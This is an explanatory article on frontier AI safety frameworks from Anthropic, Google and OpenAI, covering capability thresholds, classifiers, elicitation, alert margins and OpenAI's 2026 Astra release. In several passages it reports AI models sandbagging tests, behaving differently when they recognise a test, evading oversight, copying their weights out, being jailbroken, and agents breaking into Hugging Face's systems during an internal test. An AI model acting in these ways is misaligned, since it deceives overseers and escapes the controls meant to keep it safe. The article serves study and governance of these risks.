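# Frontier AI safety frameworks and the tools that check model capabilities and outputs

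## What is being checked: capabilities, outputs and factual claims

A frontier AI model is one at or near the highest general capability of its time. A frontier AI safety framework is a policy in which a company that builds such models sets out which of their abilities could lead to severe harm, how it will test for them, and what it will do if it finds them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical framework as a set of if-then commitments. If a model turns out to have a dangerous ability, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, the developer will add protections before releasing it, and in some cases before developing it further. The level of ability that triggers this response is called a capability threshold. The protections are called safeguards, and they range from training a model to refuse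 certain requests to guarding its files against theft.

Two kinds of automated tool are used alongside the frameworks. A classifier scores a user's message, a model's reply or the model's internal state for risk, and flags or blocks anything above a cut-off. A verifier tests whether something a model has written is true, by comparing it with evidence or with other answers from the same model, by running code, or by constructing a proof. Developers use classifiers as one of their safeguards, while verifiers are mostly used by people who want to rely on what a model tells them. A good result from a capability test, a classifier or a verifier is weak evidence about what the other two check.

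### How the frameworks came about

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first one on 19 September of that year. In *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, the UK government encouraged other developers to publish theirs before the summit it hosted that November. Anthropic (2026) later counted it as a success of its own policy that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, though Google DeepMind announced its framework eight months after Anthropic's, on 17 May 2024 (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024, *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*). Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments,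 and those without a framework agreed to publish one before the next summit, in France (UK government, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*). Four more companies signed later. By December 2025 METR listed twelve published frameworks, ten of them from the original sixteen signatories. Governments have since begun to require what had been voluntary, through California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. Companies often revise their frameworks. Anthropic's had reached version 3.4 by July 2026, and Anthropic still describes it as voluntary.

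### One question about a software flaw

Suppose someone pastes part of a web server's code into a chat with a frontier model and asks whether the code has a security flaw and what an attacker could do with it. The model replies that one function copies each incoming message into a fixed-size block of memory without checking the message's length. An attacker who sent a message that was too long could overwrite the neighbouring memory and perhaps take control of the machine. Programmers call this a buffer overflow, and it is among the oldest kinds of security flaw.

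One question about the model's capability is whether it could go further and write a working exploit, meaning a program that uses the flaw to break in. The reply does little to settle this, because nobody asked for an exploit. Testers instead run a capability evaluation, a structured test of whether a model can do something dangerous, whether or not it normally would. In this case they might put a copy of the server in a closed environment, give the model the tools a real attacker would have, and see whether it gets in. The result depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out the capability. A model that fails with a single bare instruction may succeed with better tools, more computing time or some extra training. METR found a commitment to elicitation in seven of the twelve frameworks.

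Whether the reply is harmful to give to this user is a question about output risk, and the answer depends on who is asking. The person who maintains the server needs this information to repair it, but the same information would help someone break into another company's server. The text of the reply is identical in both cases, so a classifier that sees only the text can't distinguish them. To do that, the developer has to find out more about the user. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) takes this approach for its protections against chemical and biological weapons, with access controls that let trusted users get exemptions from the classifiers. In an October 2024 plan, Anthropic said it would vet partners by considering how trustworthy they were overall and how beneficial the intended use was.

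Checking the answer for accuracy means finding out whether the flaw exists. The program may check the length of each message in a function that the user did not paste, or the model may have misread the code. A false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact is called a hallucination, and an invented flaw can come with the same line numbers and confident explanation as a real one. A verifier could build the server and send it an overlong message. If the server crashes inside the function that the model named, the claim has strong support. If nothing happens, the test is inconclusive, because the message may never have reached that function.

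### Why one answer does not settle another

The same request could lead to any of the replies below.

| What the model returns | Could it write an exploit? | Is the reply harmful to give this user? | Is the reply true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refusal, to anyone | Unknown | No | It makes no claim about the flaw |
| A correct description of the flaw, to the server's maintainer | Unknown | Very unlikely | Yes |
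| A correct description and a working exploit, to an intruder | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A confident report of a flaw that does not exist, to the maintainer | Unknown | Of no use in an attack, though it wastes the maintainer's time | No |

Refusals matter most for the frameworks because a model trained to refuse can keep the underlying ability intact. A user may reach that ability with a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to withhold. Someone who stole the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, could retrain it to stop refusing. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry therefore cover harm through stolen or modified weights as well as through its products.

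This is also a reason to test a model before adding safeguards. METR cites a case in which OpenAI judged that versions of its deep research tool without safeguards were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. If OpenAI had tested only a version that refused such requests, it would mostly have measured the refusals. A model can also perform below its ability without refusing, perhaps to avoid further scrutiny or restrictions, which researchers call sandbagging. Bengio and colleagues report that models are increasingly likely to recognise some tasks as tests and to behave differently on them than in ordinary use, which makes a low score less reliable as evidence that a model lacks an ability.

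An output's risk is also distinct from its accuracy. A classifier built to stop cyberattacks isn't designed to block a report of a nonexistent flaw, because the report is useless to an attacker, though the software's maintainer may still lose a day to it. A verifier would give the intruder's exploit full marks because the flaw is real and the program works. Judging replies by accuracy alone would mean rating that exploit above a vague but harmless warning to check how the server handles long messages.

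The questions overlap in places. A working exploit proves both that the flaw exists and that the model could write an exploit for it, at least with the help it had on that occasion. Mistakes also change how much harm a reply can do. Attack instructions with a wrong step are less useful to an attacker, while a failed repair can leave a maintainer worse off than no repair, since the maintainer now believes the server is safe. Estimating the harm from a model's replies therefore requires some idea of how often they are right. A refusal or a failed attempt does not show that the model lacks the ability, although that is the inference people are most tempted to make.

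### Who checks, and when

Developers should be the first to check a model's capabilities, and they should do so before release. In the Seoul commitments, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies agree to assess risk before they deploy a model and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They also agree to consider outside results as appropriate, such as those from independent evaluators or their home governments.

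A single test just before launch would come late if a model had crossed a threshold halfway through its training. Google DeepMind therefore planned to run what Dragan and colleagues call early warning evaluations, often enough to have notice before a model reached a dangerous level. OpenAI faced a related problem because it could now improve a model without a major new training run. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described a growing set of automated tests that could keep pace with these improvements, along with slower expert studies to check that the automated tests measured the right things.

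Models can also pose risks before their public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out different protections for each stage of a model's life: containment in closed environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring while staff use it, and protection against misuse and misalignment once outsiders have access. Capability test results are not always clear. In February 2026 Anthropic admitted that some of its models had approached a threshold and that it could not tell whether they had passed it.

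Output risk has to be checked again in every conversation, so classifiers do this work. In its 2024 plan, Anthropic described classifiers that would check the user's prompt and the model's answer in real time, updating the answer's score as the model wrote it. A cheap model would then scan the traffic more slowly and pass anything suspicious to a stronger model. Red teams, groups of people who act as attackers to find weaknesses, also look for jailbreaks before and after release, and some companies pay outsiders who report them.

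A company can do all this without deciding what level of capability would be too much. METR found safeguards for deployed models in all twelve frameworks, but capability thresholds in only nine. The frameworks from Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA had none.

The frameworks do not assign responsibility for factual accuracy. METR lists nine elements that they have in common, and none concerns whether a model's statements are true. OpenAI's criteria for choosing which risks to track help explain why. A risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy, and an ordinary mistaken bug report is neither severe nor hard to undo. Cohere's framework comes closest to covering accuracy, since it includes insecure code among the harmful outputs it tries to prevent, but a model can write insecure code without saying anything false about it.

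Whoever is about to rely on the content therefore has to check its accuracy first. In the example, the maintainer does this or runs a tool that does. A press release for the international report, which the news agency AAP carried as *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, lists hallucinations among the failures that have become less common. Even with a lower error rate, the maintainer can't be sure that this answer is correct. Somebody has to send the server an overlong message and see whether it crashes, preferably before anyone rewrites the function or warns the server's users.

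## How the frameworks define a dangerous capability

Testing for dangerous capabilities requires first defining them. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each listed the capabilities they consider dangerous, and their lists differ in the domains they cover and in the level of capability they treat as dangerous.

The three documents also date from different times. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework took effect on 8 July 2026. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which its DeepMind division first announced in 2024, reached version 3.1 on 17 April 2026. The second and current version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported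 that the company no longer thought the framework fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI still applied the version 2 thresholds to its GPT-6 Astra model at the start of September. By the end of that month, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI was also working on a framework for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk.

| Domain | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
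|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Two thresholds | One critical level, one tracked level | High and Critical |
| Cyber | None | One critical level | High and Critical |
| Manipulation | None | One critical level, marked exploratory | None |
| Automated AI research | One threshold, with two ways to meet it | Two critical levels | High and Critical |
| Misalignment | One threshold | One tracked level | Topics for research, without levels |

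Google and OpenAI use "critical" to mean different things. Google defines a critical level as one at which a model without protections may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. OpenAI calls an ability High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and reserves Critical for a "qualitatively new threat vector" with no ready precedent. A model that helped amateurs make a known biological weapon could therefore reach Google's critical level but rate only High at OpenAI. OpenAI requires safeguards for a High model before release and for a Critical one while it is still in development.

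### From a threat to a threshold

Google explains most plainly how it sets thresholds. Its staff identify the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then define the critical level as the "minimal set of capabilities" a model would need to do so. In practice, this means imagining an attacker, asking what stops that attacker today, and describing the capability that would remove the obstacle.

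Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons shows each step. The attackers are a well-resourced team, such as a programme with millions of dollars and help from people with recent doctorates from leading universities. They want a weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19, but they lack a world-leading specialist. There may be only hundreds of these specialists, and Anthropic considers their scarce expertise "currently the primary barrier". A model therefore reaches the threshold if it can "functionally substitute" for the specialist, from designing the agent through to spreading it.

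OpenAI applies the same reasoning to cyberattacks. Attacks already happen every day, but bottlenecks limit how many an attacker can carry out. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it removes those bottlenecks, since this could multiply existing attacks and upset the balance between attackers and defenders.

A threshold like this relies on a correct guess about what is stopping the weapons team. If the main obstacle is getting materials, a model that replaced the specialist would cross the threshold without making an attack much more likely. If patient help with laboratory work could make up for the missing specialist, a model could become dangerous before it crossed the threshold. Anthropic has revised its own guess, adding a threshold for moderately resourced state programmes in March 2025 and rewriting the one for novel weapons in May 2026 to "better track the threat model of concern".

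The companies also disagree about how much harm makes a capability dangerous. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's catastrophic risks are much worse than an expensive cyberattack, and include existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems".

### Ability, uplift and the risk that remains

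Some thresholds describe what a model can do regardless of who uses it. OpenAI's Critical level for cyber is one of these, and a tester can in principle check it by giving the model a target and letting it work without help. Other thresholds describe uplift, which is how much better a person or group does at a harmful task with the model than without it.

Measuring uplift requires a baseline, and each company has picked a different one. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Google compares against a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing against a world with only the best models of 2023. A fixed baseline is important because if developers compared each model only with the previous one, many small improvements could add up to a dangerous ability without any single step looking significant.

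Google's misuse thresholds require both uplift and "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm depends on how many people attempt an attack, how much the model raises their chance of success, and how much damage each success does. A two-percentage-point rise in the success rate of a thousand would-be attackers adds as much expected harm as a twenty-point rise among a hundred. Testers can measure the rise in the success rate but have to estimate the number of attackers, so deciding whether a model has reached a threshold depends partly on a forecast.

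Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are taken into account. Google sets its levels for a model without safeguards and assesses residual risk separately before release. At that later stage, it also considers what other companies offer, and treats the added risk from its own release as probably low if a rival's public model has the same ability and weaker protections. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI rated its Astra model Critical for cyber but judged that the model's safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. It announced the release two days later in its *Safety overview* (2026).

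### Biology, cyber and manipulation

Anthropic's and OpenAI's lower biology thresholds are similar. A model crosses Anthropic's if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and to deploy them. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats. On a strict reading, a model that helped a novice make a weapon but not deploy it would cross OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's.

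A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level in this domain either by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or by carrying out the whole engineering or synthesis cycle for a biological agent without human intervention once someone has connected the model to the equipment. Google has a single critical level, for uplift to "low to medium resourced actors", and no separate level for well-funded teams. Google's level also covers nuclear and radiological weapons, which OpenAI lists only as research topics, partly because the subject involves classified information.

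Google added its tracked levels in April 2026 to cover significant risks that may appear before a model reaches a critical level. Google DeepMind (2025) had sharpened the definitions of the critical levels to identify the threats that most need strict governance, and stricter definitions leave more risks below the critical level. The tracked level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons covers the same actors and scenarios as the critical one, but the attacks would do "significant but not severe harm". Google applies proportionate safeguards and risk review at this level. It assesses residual risk at both levels but asks for a safety case only at the critical one. Cyber and manipulation have no tracked level.

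Google defines a dangerous cyber capability only as "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm at severe scale. OpenAI's definition is far more detailed. A model is High if it removes bottlenecks in cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in real operations. It is Critical if it can find zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to those who could fix them, and build working exploits of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". It is also Critical if it can devise and execute a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal.

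Only Google has a threshold for manipulation. It describes a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, and Google labels it exploratory because research on manipulation is young. OpenAI's first framework had a persuasion category, whose Critical level was a model that could create content persuasive enough to make almost anyone act on a belief against their own interest. OpenAI dropped the category in version 2, arguing that persuasion does not fit its definition of severe harm. thezvi's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* rejects that argument but accepts that much of the answer to persuasion has to come from society as a whole. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for legal compliance, does cover harmful manipulation, but it may define catastrophic risk differently.

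### Automated AI research and the doubling test

All three companies worry about models that speed up AI research, because every other dangerous capability could then arrive faster than people can prepare for it. The thresholds for this capability contain the closest thing to hard numbers in any of the frameworks.

A model reaches OpenAI's High level if its effect equals giving each of the company's researchers a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches the Critical level if it can fully automate research. The early sign of this would be a superhuman research agent. The late sign would be an improvement as large as the one from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

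Google's first level is a model that "has been used" to substantially accelerate AI progress from historical rates. Under that wording, a model reaches the level only after the acceleration has happened, so Google has to rely on earlier warning signs. Its second level is a model that can fully automate the work of "any team" of Google researchers improving AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost. "Any team" could mean at least one team or every team, which would be much harder.

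Anthropic's threshold is met if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which Anthropic defines as double the usual rate. In its example of a usual year, developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, which makes a ninefold "effective scaleup". Doubling the rate would fit two such years of progress into one, for an 81-fold scaleup (9 × 9). Anthropic adds that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

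To meet Anthropic's threshold, progress must be twice the rate Anthropic would expect, and also twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or chips, accounts for much of the doubling, and that the trend would lead to still greater acceleration. OpenAI's late sign, a fivefold speed-up, is more demanding. On Anthropic's example baseline of a ninefold effective scaleup per year, that speed-up lasting a full year would mean a scaleup of 9⁵, or about 59,000.

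In July 2026 Anthropic decided that its threshold would not be crossed if AI sped up progress only enough to offset a slowdown. Suppose that progress without AI tools had slowed from ninefold to threefold a year, and that the tools brought it back up to ninefold. AI would then have doubled the rate of progress, but overall growth would be the same as before. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold because the two effects might continue to cancel out. If the slowdown ended, however, the full acceleration would appear at once. Anthropic's definition also covers a doubling it expects, so it would have had warning only if it had predicted the change.

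### Misalignment

A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Its danger depends on both its ability and what people let it do, and Anthropic's threshold includes both. The threshold applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have "extensive access to sensitive assets", and that are capable enough of independent action and subterfuge to make catastrophic sabotage plausible. The same model could meet the threshold inside an AI company, where it writes code and helps to judge safety evidence, but not as a chatbot without such access.

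Google's tracked level depends only on ability. A model reaches it when it knows enough about its situation, and is good enough at evading basic oversight, that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Doubt is enough to trigger both this threshold and Anthropic's, so the developer has to show that harm is implausible. OpenAI's Critical cyber level instead requires someone to show that the model can do what the level describes.

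OpenAI has no misalignment threshold, but it lists sandbagging, undermining safeguards, long-range autonomy and self-replication as research categories. Its threshold table calls for misalignment safeguards only at the High level for cyber, and only for large-scale use inside the company. OpenAI reasons that a model able to break out of its sandbox, a closed environment for running untrusted code, could defeat the company's means of tracking every other risk. Exactly where the cyber threshold is set is therefore unusually important. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic found version 2 better organised than the original but was still "moderately worried about the thresholds, especially for cyber".

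### Hard cases

A model that finds zero-days only with a security expert's help is not Critical under OpenAI's wording, because it needs human intervention and more than a high-level goal. It may well be High if the expert can now find ten flaws in the time that one used to take. Google's framework is based on uplift, so the model could reach the critical level even with the expert involved, if it added enough harm. Anthropic's table has no threshold for this capability.

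The amount of help also matters, since an expert might only choose the target or might supply the central idea for the exploit. OpenAI's announcement about Astra restated "without human intervention" as "without a person guiding each step". A model that needed a person to step in twice during a long task would fail the first test but pass the second. The word "many" in "many critical systems" also needed interpretation, because the expert-led assessments that OpenAI described covered a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Calling Astra Critical was the cautious reading of both phrases, and a less cautious company could have reached the opposite conclusion from the same words.

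Anthropic's table has no row for cyber, so hacking ability alone cannot cross one of its thresholds. A model as good as Astra at breaking into computers, but weak in biology and research, would fall under the table only if Anthropic relied on it enough for sabotage to be plausible. Anthropic does not present the policy as complete. Its regular Risk Reports must cover the threats in the table but can cover others, and separate rules deal with lesser harms. Anthropic's higher bar for catastrophe may partly explain the missing row, since a cyberattack costing hundreds of billions of dollars would be severe by OpenAI's definition but might not destabilise global systems. Still, anyone comparing the two companies' models on cyber risk will find a threshold only in OpenAI's framework.

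Cryptography is harder for all the frameworks to handle. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about cryptographic weaknesses they had found, then published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* on 5 December 2026. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency wanted both companies to pause this research (summarised by Digg in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, December 2026), but the joint statement announced no pause.

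Unlike a buffer overflow, a weakness in a cryptographic method lies in the mathematics, so every program that uses the method shares it, and fixing it may mean replacing the method everywhere. Such a weakness can also be a serious discovery long before anyone can use it in an attack. If a new technique cut the work of breaking a cipher from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2¹⁰⁰, researchers would be alarmed even though no existing computer could complete that many steps.

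A finding like that would not meet OpenAI's Critical level, which calls for functional exploits or complete attacks. The eventual harm could still meet OpenAI's criteria for a risk worth tracking, because it would be new and hard to undo. Anyone who had stored encrypted messages could read them once the encryption method was broken, and no later patch would make them secret again. Google would have to estimate the expected harm from an attack that nobody can yet carry out. Anthropic's threshold for automated research mentions fields where fast progress could threaten international security, which fits cryptography. But the threshold requires a model that automates or dramatically accelerates the work of large, top-tier research teams, so a handful of important results would not be enough. For now, Anthropic also evaluates only AI research. The companies' decision to restrict the findings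 was sensible and did not depend on any of these definitions.

### Who decides what "significantly" means

An obvious criticism of these definitions is that they depend on words of degree. Anthropic uses "significantly", OpenAI uses "meaningful", and Google uses "sufficient" and "substantially". In each case, the company that wants to release the model also decides whether the word applies. Google concedes that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the new Risk Reports as a welcome gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on what the company reports about itself.

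The developers reply that nobody can write the precise test years in advance. Anthropic's early policy named specific evaluations, a sixfold safety buffer, and a set share of computing power for elicitation. In October 2024 it replaced these with a general duty to show that a model was far enough from the threshold. It argued that tests fixed in advance could miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warranted, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one. By then it had also concluded that one early threshold, for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own, was set at too low a level of ability to justify the stronger safeguards it had planned.

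This is a good argument against fixing the tests, and the history of the doubling test supports it. Even with a number in the definition, Anthropic had to revise the threshold in April 2026 and again in July, and admitted that it had "proven difficult to operationalize". Vague wording can also work against the developer. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company "cannot rule out" a Critical rating for Astra. OpenAI treated this ambiguous result cautiously, pausing internal work on the model wherever that work did not yet meet its stricter security controls.

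The argument is a much weaker justification for leaving the decision with the developer. A company can keep its tests flexible and still let someone else judge whether "significantly" applies. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic warns that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's, and says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which safety arguments are adequate.

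## What developers must do to detect a dangerous capability

Under Google's procedure for deciding whether to release a model, staff first identify a risk and assess how much the model could add to it without safeguards. They then apply safeguards, assess the remaining risk and decide whether to accept it. If the first assessment finds that the model is below every capability threshold, Google considers the model's risk acceptable for further development and release, and staff do not have to show that the safeguards are adequate. The rest of the procedure therefore depends on staff noticing when a model reaches a threshold.

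### What triggers a test

Google runs a full test, which it calls a critical capability assessment, before first releasing a new frontier model outside the company. A later version needs another one only if it meets two conditions. It must have meaningful new abilities or perform materially better, and Google must believe the improvement could undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risk. A version that had become much better at translation might meet the first condition but not the second.

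To judge how much a version has improved, Google's staff examine checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, at the end of a round of post-training, when developers refine a model that has already learned from a large body of data. They consider the model's origin, size, the kinds of material it handles and its scores on general benchmarks. They may also run short versions of the dangerous capability tests. Making these tests optional is a weakness, because training on security problems could make a model much better at hacking while barely changing its general scores.

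Google can skip the full assessment for a low-risk release, such as one limited to a few trusted testers. The people responsible must first decide that the remaining risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a threshold.

OpenAI tests for its tracked capabilities during development and before release, and it may also need to reassess a model long after launch. It writes safety reports on its most capable models under European Union rules. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, it has committed to consider at least every six months whether these reports need updating. It must revise a report if further training changes what the model can do, or if new connections to other software increase the risk. A model that can only chat is less dangerous than the same model with access to a company's email and servers.

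### How hard testers have to try

Google and OpenAI both commit to elicitation, but they describe it only in general terms. Google says it will "seek to apply" suitable computing power, scaffolding and other aids. Scaffolding is software around a model that lets it use tools and work through a task in steps. Google wants to assess the systems that people are likely to build with a model, so its testers must guess how much better those systems will be than the ones available at the time of the test.

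OpenAI aims to measure the full extent of a model's capabilities. If a model may be sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), OpenAI tells testers either to find a method that overcomes this or to use a conservative upper bound for what the model could have scored. For example, if a model solved 40% of a set of hacking tasks and testers suspected that it had deliberately failed another 15%, they would have to treat its score as at least 55% unless they could overcome the sandbagging.

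Google makes an exception for automated AI research. Tests for misuse have to allow for the possibility that outsiders will try harder than Google's testers did to draw out a capability. Google does not expect anyone to put much more effort into automating AI research than it does, so it may also use its own rate of progress as evidence. This seems reasonable for a model that its researchers have used heavily for months, but the rate of progress would reveal little about a model they received last week.

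### Alert thresholds and safety margins

A model could pass one test and then cross a critical capability level well before the next test. To guard against this, Google uses "early warning evaluations", which are built around specific threats and measure how close a model is to a capability level. Google also sets an "alert threshold" below each critical level to flag models that might reach that level before the next full assessment. The alert can be based on expert judgement as well as test scores.

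Google gives no figures for these margins, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose experts judge that a model has reached the critical level for cyber if it scores 80 out of 100 on a hacking test. Each month's version scores 3 points higher than the last, and the company tests every four months. The score can rise by 12 points between tests, so the alert threshold should be no higher than 68. If a version scored 67 in January, the May version would score 79, which is above the alert threshold but still below the critical level.

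That calculation assumes the test measures everything the model can do. If better tools would add 5 points, the January version is really at 72 and its successor will be at 84 by May. The company should therefore lower the alert threshold to 63. Even then, a version just below 63 in January could have a successor at the brink of the critical level by the time the May test set off the alert, which would leave no time to prepare safeguards. If preparing them takes two months, the company needs another 6 points of margin:

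80 − (3 × 4) − 5 − (3 × 2) = 57

Faster progress would use up this margin. At 5 points a month, the same calculation gives an alert threshold of 45. The company could instead keep the threshold at 57, which would leave 8 points for growth between tests, and test about every seven weeks. Google allows for both responses if progress speeds up. Neither helps if a single training run takes a model from 50 to 80, so a company also has to test new versions as they appear.

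Wide margins also produce early alarms. If the test had measured the model's full ability, a score of 57 would leave almost eight months before the critical level at the original pace. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google's staff assess how close it is to the critical level, with outside experts if needed, and draw up a response plan. They usually add safeguards, but if the risk is still acceptable and the critical level is distant, they may change the alert threshold instead. That makes sense if the test has turned out to be much easier than a real attack. It is also the easiest response when a release is pending, so the company should have to explain it as carefully as it would explain a low score.

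### Who reviews the results and what they publish

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends which safeguards a model needs. Senior management can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The advisory group reviews a capabilities report, which covers whether a model has reached a threshold, and a safeguards report, which covers whether the protections reduce the risk enough. The Decoder reported that OpenAI planned to publish both reports with each new model.

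OpenAI noted that these reports paralleled Anthropic's, but Anthropic has since changed its approach. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, with updates in between. In each report, Anthropic considers capabilities, threats and safeguards together and estimates the overall risk. It also has to explain whether it thinks the benefits of training or deploying its models justify the risks. It redacts some sensitive details before publication and aims to have independent outsiders review the reports.

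OpenAI reports on a particular model at about the time readers can start using it. Anthropic publishes reports on a schedule, even when it has launched nothing, which is useful if its most capable model is still in internal use. The drawback is that readers may have to wait for a report on a new model. If Anthropic published a report in January and finished a much stronger model in February, the next scheduled report might not appear until July. Until then, readers would depend on an off-cycle update.

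### Internal use and external release

Testing just before release comes too late for some risks. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warned that a model used inside a company could sabotage research or copy its own weights to outside computers, and that such problems could begin during training. A check just before release could not have prevented the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents taking an internal cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

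Google and OpenAI attach different conditions to each use of a model that has reached a threshold.

| Level reached | External release | Use inside the company | Further development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, misuse | Acceptable residual risk and adequate security for the weights | Adequate security for the weights | Adequate security for the weights |
| Google, AI research and misalignment | Acceptable residual risk and adequate security for the weights | The same if the use is high-risk, otherwise only the security | Adequate security for the weights |
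| OpenAI, High | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk, and security controls | Security controls, plus misalignment safeguards for large-scale use of a model rated High for cyber | Security controls |
| OpenAI, Critical | Safeguards and security controls to a Critical standard | Safeguards and security controls to a Critical standard | A halt until OpenAI has specified that standard |

Google can meet its security condition by matching the security that others apply to similar models, or by deciding that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

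Google requires misuse safeguards only for external release, presumably because most would-be attackers are outsiders, but an employee could also misuse a model. Anthropic recommends that companies whose models can automate AI research make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access could not use those models to cause a catastrophe. It says the controls should restrain the chief executive too. For its own models at that level, Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models.

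Google's rules for AI research and misalignment cover high-risk internal use, but the full assessment is due only before the first external release. Until then, Google has to rely on tests of checkpoints and evidence from its own research to find out whether the rules apply. If Google's researchers used a model to write code for six months before its launch, it could reach the capability level at which the rules apply long before the full assessment.

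### The Astra decision

OpenAI first had to apply its Critical level on 6 August 2026, when, after several days of tests, it concluded that it could not rule out a Critical rating for the cyber capabilities of its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI announced this on 7 August, paused the work on Astra that fell short of its new security controls, and extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent, including in training and testing. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) quoted a White House official as saying that the company had voluntarily told the government about the delay.

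On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time the company had paused any part of AI development over safety concerns.

It is unclear how much of the pause was due to the threshold. In its announcement, OpenAI cited both the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", yet two weeks later it wrote that it had paused training after that incident to strengthen its systems.

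OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, it designated Astra as Critical but judged its safeguards sufficient. It released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement.

The framework calls on OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards and security standards. OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra. It continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls, and four days before the formal designation, it restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra. OpenAI can reasonably reply that it had set the new requirements by then, and that it had acted on a suspicion instead of waiting for a firm result. Outsiders still can't easily tell which work stopped because of the threshold and which would have stopped anyway.

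### The reviews OpenAI added in November

OpenAI has since moved more of its checks to before release. In September it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In November it described safety reviews that a model must pass before moving from research to staff use, and again before public release. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), each review covers both the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short.

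OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may examine decisions at any stage, and a board committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the company's nonprofit arm, oversees its work. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, sees early signs that the nonprofit is supervising the company less closely than its agreements with state attorneys general intended, and thinks it may lack the staff and access to supervise it that closely. The campaign group acknowledges that much of the relevant information is not public.

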